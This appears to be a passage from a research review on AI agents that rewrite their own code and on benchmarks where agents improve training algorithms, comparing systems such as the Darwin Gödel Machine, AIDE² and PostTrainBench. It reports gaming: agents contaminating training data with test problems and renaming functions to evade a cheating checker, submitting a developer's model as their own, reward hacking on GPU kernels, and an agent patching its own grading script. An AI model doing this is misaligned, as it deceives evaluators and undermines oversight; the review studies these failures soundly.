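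Finding the mechanism doesn't by itself reveal the objective, either. The two lever agents explore in the same way and differ only in which input they respond to. To tell them apart, a tester must think to separate the lamp from the reward, and an agent trained on billions of generated tasks may depend on cues that no tester has thought of.

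## Experiments with agents that rewrite their own code

In recent years, several research groups have built agents that improve themselves by rewriting readable code. These agents change their harness and leave the weights of the language model inside it alone. Most of them repeat the same loop:

1. Choose an existing version of the agent.
2. Propose an improvement, usually after reading logs of that version's work.
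3. Edit the code to make a new version.
4. Run the new version on a set of tasks and score the results.
5. Keep or discard it.

The loop becomes recursive if the new version carries out steps 2 and 3 in the next round. An agent that edits code better may then also edit itself better. *Dalek* (2026) describes an early and minimal case called STOP, in which a program that improves other programs receives its own code as input. The program's average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 and fell with weaker models, which suggests that the loop works only if the model is already fairly good at programming.

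Five later systems differ in what they can rewrite and how they decide what to keep. Two of them, SelfSearch and ELITE, skip step 4.

| System | What it can rewrite | What stays fixed, besides the language model | When it keeps a new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A coding agent | The prompt that asks for improvements, the choice of parents, the tests | If it runs and can still edit code |
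| Hyperagents | An agent and its improver | The choice of parents, the tasks, the scoring | If it runs |
| AIDE² | A research agent | The improver, the tasks, the budgets, the grading | If its hidden grade is the best so far |
| SelfSearch | An agent that also improves itself | The program that runs the agent and records its work | If it runs |
| ELITE | A coding agent | The procedure for combining changes, the technical checks | If it passes the checks |

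### An archive of coding agents

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the Gödel machine's requirement of proof with benchmark scores. The first agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one that ran commands and one that could only view or replace whole files. The tasks came from SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages.

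*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the fixed prompt that starts each improvement. The prompt gives a language model the agent's code, the log of one task, the agent's attempted solution and the test results, including those from tests that the agent couldn't see while working. The model must write an issue report for a programmer, describing one improvement that would help on any project. The agent then makes that change to its own code.

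The system keeps every new version that runs and can still edit code, however low its score. The score only affects how often that version becomes a parent. Hyperagents uses a similar rule, in which a version with score α and n working children has the weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − m))) × 1/(1 + n)

where m is the average of the three best scores. Suppose an archive holds versions with scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, which have three children, one child and none. Their chances of selection are 26%, 36% and 38%. The weakest version is the likeliest parent because the system hasn't yet tried to build on it.

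This loose acceptance rule lets the system keep changes that help only later. In the SWE-bench run, the best agent's lineage included two versions that scored below their parents.

The SWE-bench run produced 80 new versions in about two weeks, and the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a second run, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided it, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Nearly a third of the gain on the 50 tasks was therefore luck or specific to those tasks.

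Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with one part removed at a time. When the original agent made all the changes, scores improved early and then levelled off. When the system kept only its latest version instead of an archive, it made very little progress on SWE-bench.

The successful changes were sensible engineering that let the agent view files by line, replace single passages, make several attempts at a task, and have a model pick the best one. They also helped when the agent ran on other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the figures were 23.0% and 33.0%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the one evolved on Polyglot. Transfer in the other direction was weak, with the SWE-bench score rising from 20.0% to 24.5%.

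A later replication found less transfer. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, reran the Darwin Gödel Machine with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 60 tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. They also ran the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor that judges an agent by how well its descendants do. The table gives average success rates over three runs:

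| | Tasks used in the search | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |

Both systems improved greatly on the tasks they had practised and hardly at all elsewhere. With another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, each system did gain 6 points on SWE-bench Verified in a single run, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine also gained 8 on Polyglot. Ren and colleagues were promoting a rival method, ELITE, but their result is still a serious warning that gains may not transfer to other tasks. ELITE gained 9.3 and 5.3 points on the two transfer benchmarks from the same DeepSeek starting point, so general improvements were possible.

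The Darwin Gödel Machine also selects parents on the assumption that agents that solve more coding tasks will produce better successors. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* instead estimates an agent's potential for further improvement from the scores of its descendants, and reports finding better agents in less time than earlier searches. In its experiments, an agent's own score did not reliably predict this potential.

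### Letting the improver change itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine can get better at improving itself because its tasks and its self-modification both consist of programming. Zhang and colleagues point out that learning to write better poems, for example, doesn't teach an agent to edit its own code. To address this, they propose the hyperagent, a single program containing a task agent and an improver that can rewrite both the task agent and itself.

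They started with almost nothing. The task agent made one call to a language model and returned the response. The improver had two general tools, the results of earlier versions, the number of rounds left, and an instruction to modify any part of the code. There were four domains:

- coding, with Polyglot;
- paper review, in which the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a research paper;
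- robot reward design, in which the agent writes the reward used to train a simulated four-legged robot;
- maths grading, in which the agent marks solutions to Olympiad problems, reserved for tests of transfer.

In the robot domain, the system practised writing rewards for walking forward. The held-out task was to write a reward for raising the robot's body as high as possible, which the robot does best by jumping.

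Each method had five runs. In coding, the median score on the full benchmark rose from 0.084 to 0.267 with the editable improver, and from 0.142 to 0.307 with the fixed improver of the Darwin Gödel Machine. The editable improver therefore showed no visible advantage in coding, the domain for which people had designed the fixed one.

For paper review and robot rewards, a single run of 100 rounds worked on both domains together. The table gives median scores on held-out tasks, with 95% confidence intervals:

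| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improver | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by people | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
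| Existing human-made solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The system learned less about reviewing papers than the rise in its score from 0.0 to 0.710 suggests. The initial agent scored zero because its answers weren't in the required format, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the early improvement came from learning that format. One intermediate version accepted 94% of papers and still scored 52%, so an agent can get about half right with little judgement. The lead of 0.08 over the existing human-made reviewer is a fairer measure of the gain.

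Hyperagents did significantly better than the two versions with a part removed and the unadapted Darwin Gödel Machine. With five pairs of runs, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test used here can give p < 0.05 only if it is one-sided and all five differences have the same sign. The advantage over the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to each domain was not significant in either domain. The system therefore reached about the level of a human-designed improver from a nearly blank start, which saves handcrafting, but it didn't clearly surpass it.

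To measure the improver separately, Zhang and colleagues define improvement@k, or imp@k. They freeze an improver, let it generate up to k new task agents from a starting agent A and its descendants, and pick the one with the best validation score, A*. Then

imp@k = test score of A* − test score of A

If A scores 0.20 and A* scores 0.45 after 50 new versions, imp@50 is 0.25. For the transfer test, they took hyperagents that had developed on paper review and robot rewards and gave them the unfamiliar task of maths grading:

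| Carried over from the earlier domains | imp@50 on maths grading | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task agent and improver | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 |
| Improver only | 0.620 | 0.550–0.660 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0–0.560 |
| Neither | 0.0 | 0.0–0.130 |

The improver accounts for nearly all of the benefit, so something about how to improve an agent transferred between domains. Improvers from the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine scored 0.0 on the same test. The starting agents again scored zero, partly because of the answer format, so 0.630 also includes the gain from fixing the format.

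The logs show that one improver wrote code to record scores and compare recent averages with older ones. The improvers also acquired a memory of findings and plans. According to one stored note, version 55 was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, version 64 was better balanced, and the next version should combine them. Good researchers in any field keep notes like these, which explains why keeping them also helped with maths grading.

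The advantage faded when the improvers could keep changing. After 200 rounds on maths grading, systems that began with transferred hyperagents scored 0.640 and those that began from scratch scored 0.610, a difference that was not significant. Experience from other domains gave the system a head start but may not have raised the level it could eventually reach. Zhang and colleagues also combined a transferred improver with ProofAutoGrader, an existing human-made grader. The best resulting agent raised accuracy on the full benchmark from 0.561 to 0.601.

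### Hidden grades and equal budgets

An agent that makes several attempts at each task uses more computation, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better design. *Dalek* cites a comparison in which automatic changes to the harness didn't consistently beat simply spending more computation on each task when feedback and computing budgets were equal.

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by setting a fixed dollar budget for each task. Their system, AIDE², from the company Weco AI, has two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent edits code to raise a score that it can see. When the budget runs out, the agent submits one solution, which receives a private score on data the agent has never seen. The agent's grade is its average private score over many tasks. The tasks cover machine-learning engineering,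 heuristics for combinatorial problems, and harness design.

In the outer loop, a second agent reads the earlier versions and their grades and rewrites the best one. The rewrite replaces that version only if it gets a higher grade. The outer agent was Weco's own product, which people had developed over two years, and it ran on Claude Opus 4.7. The research agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model.

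In eight days without human intervention, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the gate accepted seven. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, exceeding the 0.749 scored by Weco's product. In two further runs, the gate accepted two and four rewrites. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best agent on the visible scores, so hiding the grade made a difference.

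The seven accepted rewrites raised the grade by about 0.011 each on average. Srikanth and colleagues describe differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as small compared with the variation between runs, so some of the seven may have passed by luck. Four benchmarks that played no part in the selection provide a better test. The table shows the initial agent, the best agents after 47 and 85 rewrites, and the human-made product:

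| Benchmark | Initial | After 47 | After 85 | Human-made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (combinatorial contests) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The gains extend beyond the selection tasks, including to weather forecasting, which resembles none of them. But the weather result comes from three runs of a single task, and on FML-Bench the final agent's lead over the human-made agent is well within the margin of error. The final agent clearly beats the one from step 47 only on ALE-Bench, so most of the general progress came in the first half of the search.

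Much of the improvement came from better use of a limited budget. The initial agent put its whole history into each prompt and always built on its highest-scoring solution. The final agent read a short summary instead, which made its prompts 7 to 50 times smaller by the end of a run and left money for more attempts. It also divided its effort among five styles of solution, such as conservative changes and aggressive rewrites, and regularly continued the best solution in a different style.

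Srikanth and colleagues found that reward hacking became less common as their search progressed, although selecting agents by score might be expected to produce agents that game the score. They tested the agents on GPU kernels, small programs that carry out a model's calculations on graphics processors. The agents optimised each kernel for speed in isolation, and the researchers then inserted it into a real training program. They counted reward hacking if the kernel was more than 2% faster in isolation but lost over half of that speed-up in training, or crashed there. The rate fell from 55% for the initial agent to 39% at step 47 and 32% at step 85, compared with 39% for the human-made product.

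This result is encouraging because nobody had selected for it directly. But it comes from only 38 combinations of kernel and training program, so the final agent's lead over the human-made one is about three cases. The measure also can't distinguish an agent that exploits the test from one whose kernel simply works badly in context. One plausible cause of the result is a reminder in the final agent's prompts that the score will depend on hidden data and that it should prefer robust solutions. Srikanth and colleagues could not identify which rewrites were responsible.

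The final agent's code was hard to interpret. It included a rule for avoiding lucky high scores, but when the researchers replayed the rule, it never changed which solution the agent chose. The code also patched a private scoring script that had marked every test case as failed whenever one crashed. The patch fixed a real fault, but it also shows that the agent's code could affect how the system graded the agent's work. Hiding the data doesn't prevent this on its own.

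### Improving without task scores

Scoring each new version takes a lot of compute, and the system can overfit to the scores. *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) removes task scores from the search. Its agent learns instead from records of its earlier attempts to modify itself, including its reasoning, tool use, errors and code changes.

Two lines of agents develop side by side for ten generations. One line has instructions to develop new capabilities, and the other to get better at changing its approach when something fails. In each generation, both agents read the two records from the previous generation, and each edits a copy of its own code, which becomes the next agent in its line. The agents can test whether their tools work, but they see no benchmark tasks or results.

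For example, an agent in the fifth generation shortened long lines in its search results by cutting out the middle, which sometimes removed the text it was searching for. In the next generation, an agent in the other lineage noticed this in the records and centred each excerpt on the matching text. The first lineage then reproduced the fault and adopted the fix.

Yang and colleagues evaluated only the final agents. Stronger models from the GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 families made the edits, and cheaper ones solved the tasks:

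| Success rate | GPT: initial | GPT: capability line | GPT: adaptive line | DeepSeek: initial | DeepSeek: capability line | DeepSeek: adaptive line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.0% | 77.5% | 75.0% | 81.7% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 53.3% | 60.0% | 58.3% | 68.3% | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 43.8% | 55.1% | 44.9% | 65.2% | 73.0% | 71.9% |

The average of the two lines improved in all six cases, but unevenly. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work in a command line, one GPT agent solved ten more tasks than the initial agent and the other solved one more. The DeepSeek search cost $4.03, about half as much as two searches guided by scores, and its results were competitive with theirs.

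A search without scores still needs human guidance. Yang and colleagues refined their instructions over several pilot searches by reading what the agents did, without testing them on benchmarks. They adapted their starting agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine's, and it had the same crude editing tool. Both systems then developed line-by-line viewing and text replacement, which resemble tools that people had already designed for coding agents. Some of the gain in such experiments therefore comes from rediscovering standard tools that the starting agent lacked.

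In each round of ELITE, a system by Ren and colleagues, a language model proposes seven improvements to an agent and implements each one in a separate copy. It then compares the code of the seven copies, looks for ideas that fit together, and writes a new version that combines them. Automatic checks confirm that the new version runs and can use its tools, but not that it solves tasks better.

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ELITE scored 85.6% on the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks in about five hours, while the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 86.7% in 43 hours. ELITE also improved mini-swe-agent, an established human-made agent, running on Claude Opus 5.5. Its score rose from 71.7% to 83.3%, and it gained 8 points on SWE-bench Verified and 6 on Polyglot. This is evidence that self-rewriting can do more than repair a deliberately simple starting agent.

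The acceptance gate mattered a great deal. Without the technical checks, ELITE's agents finished below their starting scores on all three benchmarks, at 59.4%, 51.3% and 45.3%. In another variant, the system tested the seven copies on 30 of the Pro tasks and kept the best one instead of combining them. This variant reached 91.7% on the Pro tasks but only 62.0% on Polyglot, compared with ELITE's 69.3%. It had only one run, but the results are what one would expect if selecting agents by score fits them to the tasks used for scoring.

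### Whether better agents make better improvers

*Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) sets a strict standard for recursive self-improvement, requiring the changed improvement process to produce a better next improvement than a frozen copy of the old process would. Few experiments test this directly. In the main AIDE² run, the human-made agent wrote all 99 proposals. Each rewrite built on the last, but no improved agent helped improve the next one.

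Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test, which compared the discovered agent from step 47 with the human-made one in the role of outer agent. Both had to improve the same research agent in three runs of 50 steps. Their average final scores were almost the same, at 0.780 and 0.782. The discovered agent seemed to approach its final level sooner, after about 20 steps instead of 40, but three runs are too few to establish a difference, and more would have been too expensive. The test gives no sign that the discovered agent was a much worse improver than the human-made one, or that it was better.

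SelfSearch included a similar comparison. When the initial agent made every edit, while still reading the records and building on the latest code, average success on SWE-bench Verified was 1.7 points lower with GPT and 2.9 points lower with DeepSeek than when the evolving agent made the edits. These differences are small, at two to four tasks out of 120, and come from one search per condition.

A weak improver may also look good if it starts with a promising agent. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Revision Consequences*, deal with this by restoring an earlier state and running the search from it twice, once with the old improvement instructions and once with the new. If the old instructions raise a score by 4 points and the new ones by 7, the revision is credited with 3 points, however good the starting state was. Their system keeps a revision only if this difference,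 averaged over two states, is positive. It had the highest average performance in all six combinations of model and benchmark tested, and the learned instructions still worked after the researchers erased the agent's accumulated skills. The system revises written instructions but does not change the search code.

The best evidence that an improver has improved is the transfer test in Hyperagents, where changing only the improver raised the result from 0.0 to 0.620. But that test compares a practised improver with one that began with little more than a one-line instruction. Showing acceleration would require a series of such comparisons, in which each new improver beats the last by a growing margin with the same resources. No experiment here has shown that, and Zhang and colleagues say their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

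The frozen language model may be what limits these systems, though a better harness can make up for some weakness in the model. On ALE-Bench, with a budget of $20 per run for each, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 in AIDE²'s final harness, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 in the initial harness. On MLE-Bench, however, the final harness gave Fable 5 no clear gain.

Yet scores that level off don't prove that the model is what limits the agent. According to *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), self-revision slows whenever the set of changes an agent can reach stays fixed, and new tools or tests can enlarge that set without changing the weights. Its data on AI coding show progress levelling off, but human programmers who worked before AI tools levelled off in the same way, so the data don't identify the cause.

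## Benchmarks that ask AI agents to improve a training algorithm

The experiments with self-rewriting agents investigated the causes of gains in a few systems. Benchmarks compare how well many agents do the same job, and researchers can also examine the submitted code to see what agents choose to change. In the benchmarks described here, agents try to improve how another model learns. The agents don't improve themselves, so the results cover only one step of recursive self-improvement.

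### Ten training algorithms

Chi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI-Bench*, collected ten research repositories, each with a working algorithm of a different type. One fine-tunes a small language model on programming problems, and another uses reinforcement learning to teach a model Sokoban. Two involve no training in their original form. The first averages the weights of 72 image models, and the second prunes a language model by removing 70% of its weights in a single pass. Every task follows the same procedure:

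1. The agent has four hours on one B300 graphics processor to read the repository, rewrite its code and run experiments. It can use a quick proxy test as often as it likes.
2. It submits only the changed source code, without any models it has trained.
3. A fresh copy of the repository runs the new code from the start, for up to twelve hours.
4. An evaluator hidden from the agent scores up to three saved versions of the resulting model, and the best score counts.

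Chi and colleagues put each repository's original code through the same rerun and evaluation. Because of the clean rerun, an agent has to submit a procedure that works again without its help, rather than a model that happened to turn out well.

An agent may already have encountered some of the hidden evaluator's test data. In one task, the quick test contains 512 of the 2,985 examples used in the final test. An agent could therefore fit its code to part of the final test, although it could never see its final score.

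The tasks use different measures, so Chi and colleagues convert each result to a common scale. A model with no information about the task scores 0, the original algorithm scores 0.1, and the best possible result scores 1. A submission that beats the original scores

0.1 + 0.9 × (fraction of the remaining distance closed)

In the pruning task, the share of this distance that a submission closes depends on whether it is measured in perplexity or in loss. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between. Its best possible value is 1, which corresponds to a loss of 0. One submission reduced perplexity from the original code's 53.4 to 16.2, which closes (53.4 − 16.2)/(53.4 − 1) = 71% of the distance in raw units. But perplexity is the exponential of the model's average loss, so the loss fell only from ln 53.4 = 3.98 to ln 16.2 = 2.79. The score is based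 on loss, so the submission closed (3.98 − 2.79)/3.98 = 30% of the distance and scored 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.37.

### How the agents scored

The study covered six language models, each in a standard coding harness. Five of them ran at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts. This made 29 configurations, and each attempted every task once:

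| Model | Effort levels | Mean score | Best single configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 5 | 0.250 | 0.288 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 0.191 | 0.245 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 | 0.174 | 0.174 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 | 0.145 | 0.216 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6 | 0.135 | 0.228 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | 0.117 | 0.147 |

The mean score over all 290 attempts was 0.166, and 124 attempts scored below 0.1, the score for leaving the code unchanged. Nineteen of these produced no usable model and scored zero. About 80 scored at least 0.09, only slightly worse than the original code, and chance could explain some of those results.

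Large gains came mostly in two tasks, Sokoban and pruning, where the average scores were 0.34 and 0.33. The average across the other eight tasks was 0.12. In the programming task, the best of the 29 attempts raised the success rate from 12.7% to 13.8%, and most attempts lowered it.

The low averages don't show that agents are far behind human experts. A perplexity of 1 would require a model to predict every word of the test text with certainty, which no person or machine can do. The original algorithms don't show how much experts could improve them in four hours, because nobody tested that. An expert might score 0.15 or 0.5. The scores also describe agents from August 2026, and stronger models are now available.

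### Settings or the learning itself

Chi and colleagues also had a language model classify what each submission changed, excluding submissions from Kimi K3. Some changes affect only the run, such as its length, its step size, which saved version to keep, or how many weights to train. Others affect how the model learns, by altering the loss, the feedback, the update rule or the training data. Of the 263 submissions with a classifiable change, the 122 that changed how the model learns had an average score of 0.226, and the 141 that changed only the run had an average of 0.126.

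This gap of 0.100 doesn't measure the effect of changing the learning procedure. Suppose two agents make the same number of attempts, and the strong one scores 0.25 and the weak one 0.10 whatever they change. If the strong agent alters the learning procedure in 80% of its attempts and the weak one in 20%, the attempts that alter it average 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.22. The rest average 0.13, which leaves a gap of 0.09 even though altering the procedure made no difference to either agent's score.

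Chi and colleagues point out that the stronger systems in the study changed the learning procedure more often. Excluding Sokoban shrinks the gap to 0.182 against 0.128, so the choice of task mattered too. Submissions that changed the learning procedure still did better within four of the five models, so changing it may have a real effect. To measure that effect, researchers could randomly forbid some agents from changing the learning procedure.

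Comparing levels of reasoning effort is closer to an experiment, because the researchers set the level. From the lowest level to the highest, the share of submissions that changed the learning procedure rose from 8% to 64%, and the mean score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Only the GPT-5.6 models ran at the lowest level, but their average alone rose by a similar amount. More effort also led agents to run more tests and fail less often, so the higher scores don't show how much changing the learning procedure helped. Claude Opus 5 did best at medium effort.

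The most successful submissions redefined the task. In Sokoban, several agents dropped reinforcement learning, generated many puzzles, labelled each step with the best move and trained the model to imitate those moves. The solve rate rose from 17% to 100%. In the pruning task, one agent reduced the perplexity to about 13 by adding two rounds of training after pruning, in which the smaller model learned to imitate the unpruned model. Some of that gain comes from extra computation, because the original code prunes once and stops.

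These were good engineering decisions, but they combined known methods and did not produce new general algorithms. Imitating the best moves works for Sokoban because a program can find them, but programs cannot find the best responses for most of the tasks people train language models on. A later AI system would therefore benefit less from this work than one might expect from the perfect score.

### How much to leave open

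Other benchmarks give agents different amounts of freedom, which affects what their scores mean:

| Benchmark | What the agent can change | What stays fixed | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI4AI-Bench | All the training code | Starting model, time, final test | The original algorithm |
| PostTrainBench | Training data, method and settings, with web access | Base model, time, final test | The developer's own trained version |
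| MLS-Bench | One component of a learning system | The other code, shared settings, a limit on model size | The best human methods that the researchers could reproduce |
| FML-bench | Listed files, using the agent's own search strategy | Language model, code editor, number of steps | The original method and other agents |

Of the benchmarks in this section, *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) leaves the most decisions to the agent. It tests post-training, the stage that turns a model trained to predict text into a useful assistant. Each agent gets one of four small base models, one of seven target tests, and ten hours on a single H100 processor, but no starter code or training data. Models trained by the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code harness, averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the versions their developers had post-trained.

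Much of the agents' gain probably came from teaching the models to answer in the right format, since the base models scored 18.1% without any training when their prompts included a few worked examples. But on narrow targets, agents could beat the developers' own versions of the models. One agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of using software tools, compared with 67% for Google's version, which also has to handle many other tasks.

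Despite this freedom, every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. Only Claude agents added reinforcement learning, usually in a small minority of tasks. The agents put most of their effort into the data and the settings. PostTrainBench measures whether an agent can produce a better model, so an agent can score high without a better learning algorithm.

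Newer agents have come much closer to the developers' results. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reports scores for three of the four base models. With Qwen3-4B, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 36.5%, compared with 4.5% for the base model and 44.8% for the official version. It closed 79% of the gap between them, whereas the best agent in March had closed 36% of the gap across all four models. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Qwen3-4B may be easier to improve than the others. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than the official version in tool use (93.5% against 84%) but much lower in creative writing (13.6% against 49.2%).

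The harness also affects these scores a great deal. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own harness and 7.7% in an open-source one, so it helps that Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page lists the harness with each score on the public leaderboard. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several later systems that raised scores by organising the agent's work, for example with a shared record of earlier data experiments. RSI-Dojo itself generates practice tasks that developers can use to train a model to be better at post-training.

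Freedom also gives agents more ways to cheat. Rank and colleagues used a language model to check each run for forbidden data or models, and gave flagged runs the score of the untrained model. The checker raised 23 flags in one set of agents, 12 of them in Claude Opus 4.6's 84 runs. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 copied test problems into its training data and renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to detect. Another agent, Kimi K2.5, failed to train a working model and submitted the developer's version instead.

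Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding such shortcuts. Their results support this only weakly, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags.

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) closes most of these routes. It lets the agent edit only one component, such as an optimiser or a loss function, in each of 140 tasks. It also fixes the training length and batch size, and rejects models above a size limit. Without that limit, some agents beat the best human methods just by making the model larger.

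A method must also work in at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes. The task score is the geometric mean of the results, so one poor result lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. If a method scores 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.57, but the geometric mean is (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.4.

On a scale of 0 to 100, the best human methods averaged 42.6. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 28.1 on its first test and 36.0 after up to three tests. Its average was higher than theirs in two of the twelve areas, robotics (45.6 against 41.7) and optimisation and theory (50.1 against 41.3). The best human methods are a closer measure of human expertise than a theoretical optimum, but they came from published research, while the agents were limited to 20 actions and three tests.

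Lyu and colleagues conclude that agents find tuning easier than inventing methods. The evidence is clearer for weaker models, which did better when told to tune an existing method than when told to invent one. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about equally well with either instruction. Experts who read the submissions found that most of them recombined parts of the human methods supplied with the task, and that new mechanisms were rare.

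More search didn't reliably help. Lyu and colleagues tried an evolutionary search and also trained the agent's model further, with two settings visible and a third hidden. Scores on the visible settings held steady or rose, but scores on the hidden setting fell. Ren and colleagues found that selection had a similar effect when they tested the Darwin Gödel Machine on new tasks.

FML-bench isolates the agent's search strategy, the part that AIDE² rewrites automatically. The first version, *FML-bench* (2025), had eight tasks, and the current one has 18. In *FML-bench* (2026), Zou, Lam and colleagues ran six research agents with the same language model, GPT-5.4, and the same code editor, so they differed only in how they chose what to try next. Each agent had 100 steps per task and three separate runs.

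The simplest agent did almost as well as the most complicated one. Autoresearch, a program by Andrej Karpathy, keeps an edit only if it immediately improves the validation score. Its average improvement on held-out tests was 0.192, on a scale where 1 is the full range of each task's measure. The AI Scientist v2, which explores many branches and keeps a journal, achieved 0.193. Autoresearch did well when many small edits helped, but stopped making progress when few did.

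Zou and colleagues then built an agent that starts like Autoresearch and explores several branches once progress stops, and it beat all six. They got the idea from these results, so success on new tasks would be stronger evidence that it works.

### Agents against classical optimisers

If agents mostly adjust settings, they need to be compared with programs designed to do that. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison using Karpathy's Autoresearch. The task was to improve a training script for a language model with about 50 million parameters, using five-minute trials. Every method had 24 hours of training time and three separate runs.

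Besides random search, the study included three classical methods. TPE estimates which values occur more often in good trials than in bad ones, and samples more of them. SMAC uses a large set of decision trees to predict which untried settings will do well. CMA-ES draws new settings from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts it towards those that worked. These methods could change 14 numerical or categorical settings. One version of the agent had the same limits, and another could rewrite the whole script. The measure is the number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better:

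| Method | What it could change | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Original script | Nothing | About 0.991 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | The whole script | 0.9814 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 |
| SMAC | 14 settings | 0.9778 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | The whole script | 0.9770 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
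| CMA-ES combined with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

Chi and colleagues cite this study as evidence that agents' edits behave like hyperparameter search (the tuning of such settings) and lose to CMA-ES and TPE. This fairly describes the results with Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small model, but not those with the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, which did better than CMA-ES and SMAC on average and trailed TPE by only 0.0002, about a tenth of the typical variation between runs. The study also compared the quality of the trained models and did not sort the agents' edits into tuning and changes to the learning algorithm.

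The classical methods also had some human help. A program extracted the 14 settings from the script, but people chose the range of values for each. The agent that rewrote the script needed no such ranges, which is an advantage if the aim is to reduce handcrafting. However, the comparison did not count the time the language models took to produce their suggestions.

*Greedy Is a Strong Default* (2026) reports a similar result for tuning XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. CMA-ES slightly outperformed an agent because it found unusual combinations of settings that the language model was unlikely to suggest.

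The best method in Ferreira and colleagues' study combined CMA-ES with a language model. CMA-ES proposed every trial, but in 30% of them the language model was given the optimiser's internal state and could replace the proposal. In one trial, the model changed the network's attention pattern to one that needs less memory and rounded the batch sizes to powers of two, which suit the hardware. CMA-ES cannot draw on such knowledge because it learns only from the results of its trials. However, CMA-ES had to keep control of most trials. When Qwen3.5-27B controlled 80% of them, the result was 0.9902, worse than random search.

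## Reports from laboratories and the judgement of researchers

AI4AI-Bench and similar benchmarks use small models and a few hours of computing. AI developers can observe AI contributing to research at full scale, on systems that outsiders can't use, but they also choose what to measure and publish. Most of what they report is AI helping people with research, though in a few cases an AI system changed how a model learns.

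### Claude at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Some of the code was also for work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as more than 800 fixes for one class of software error.

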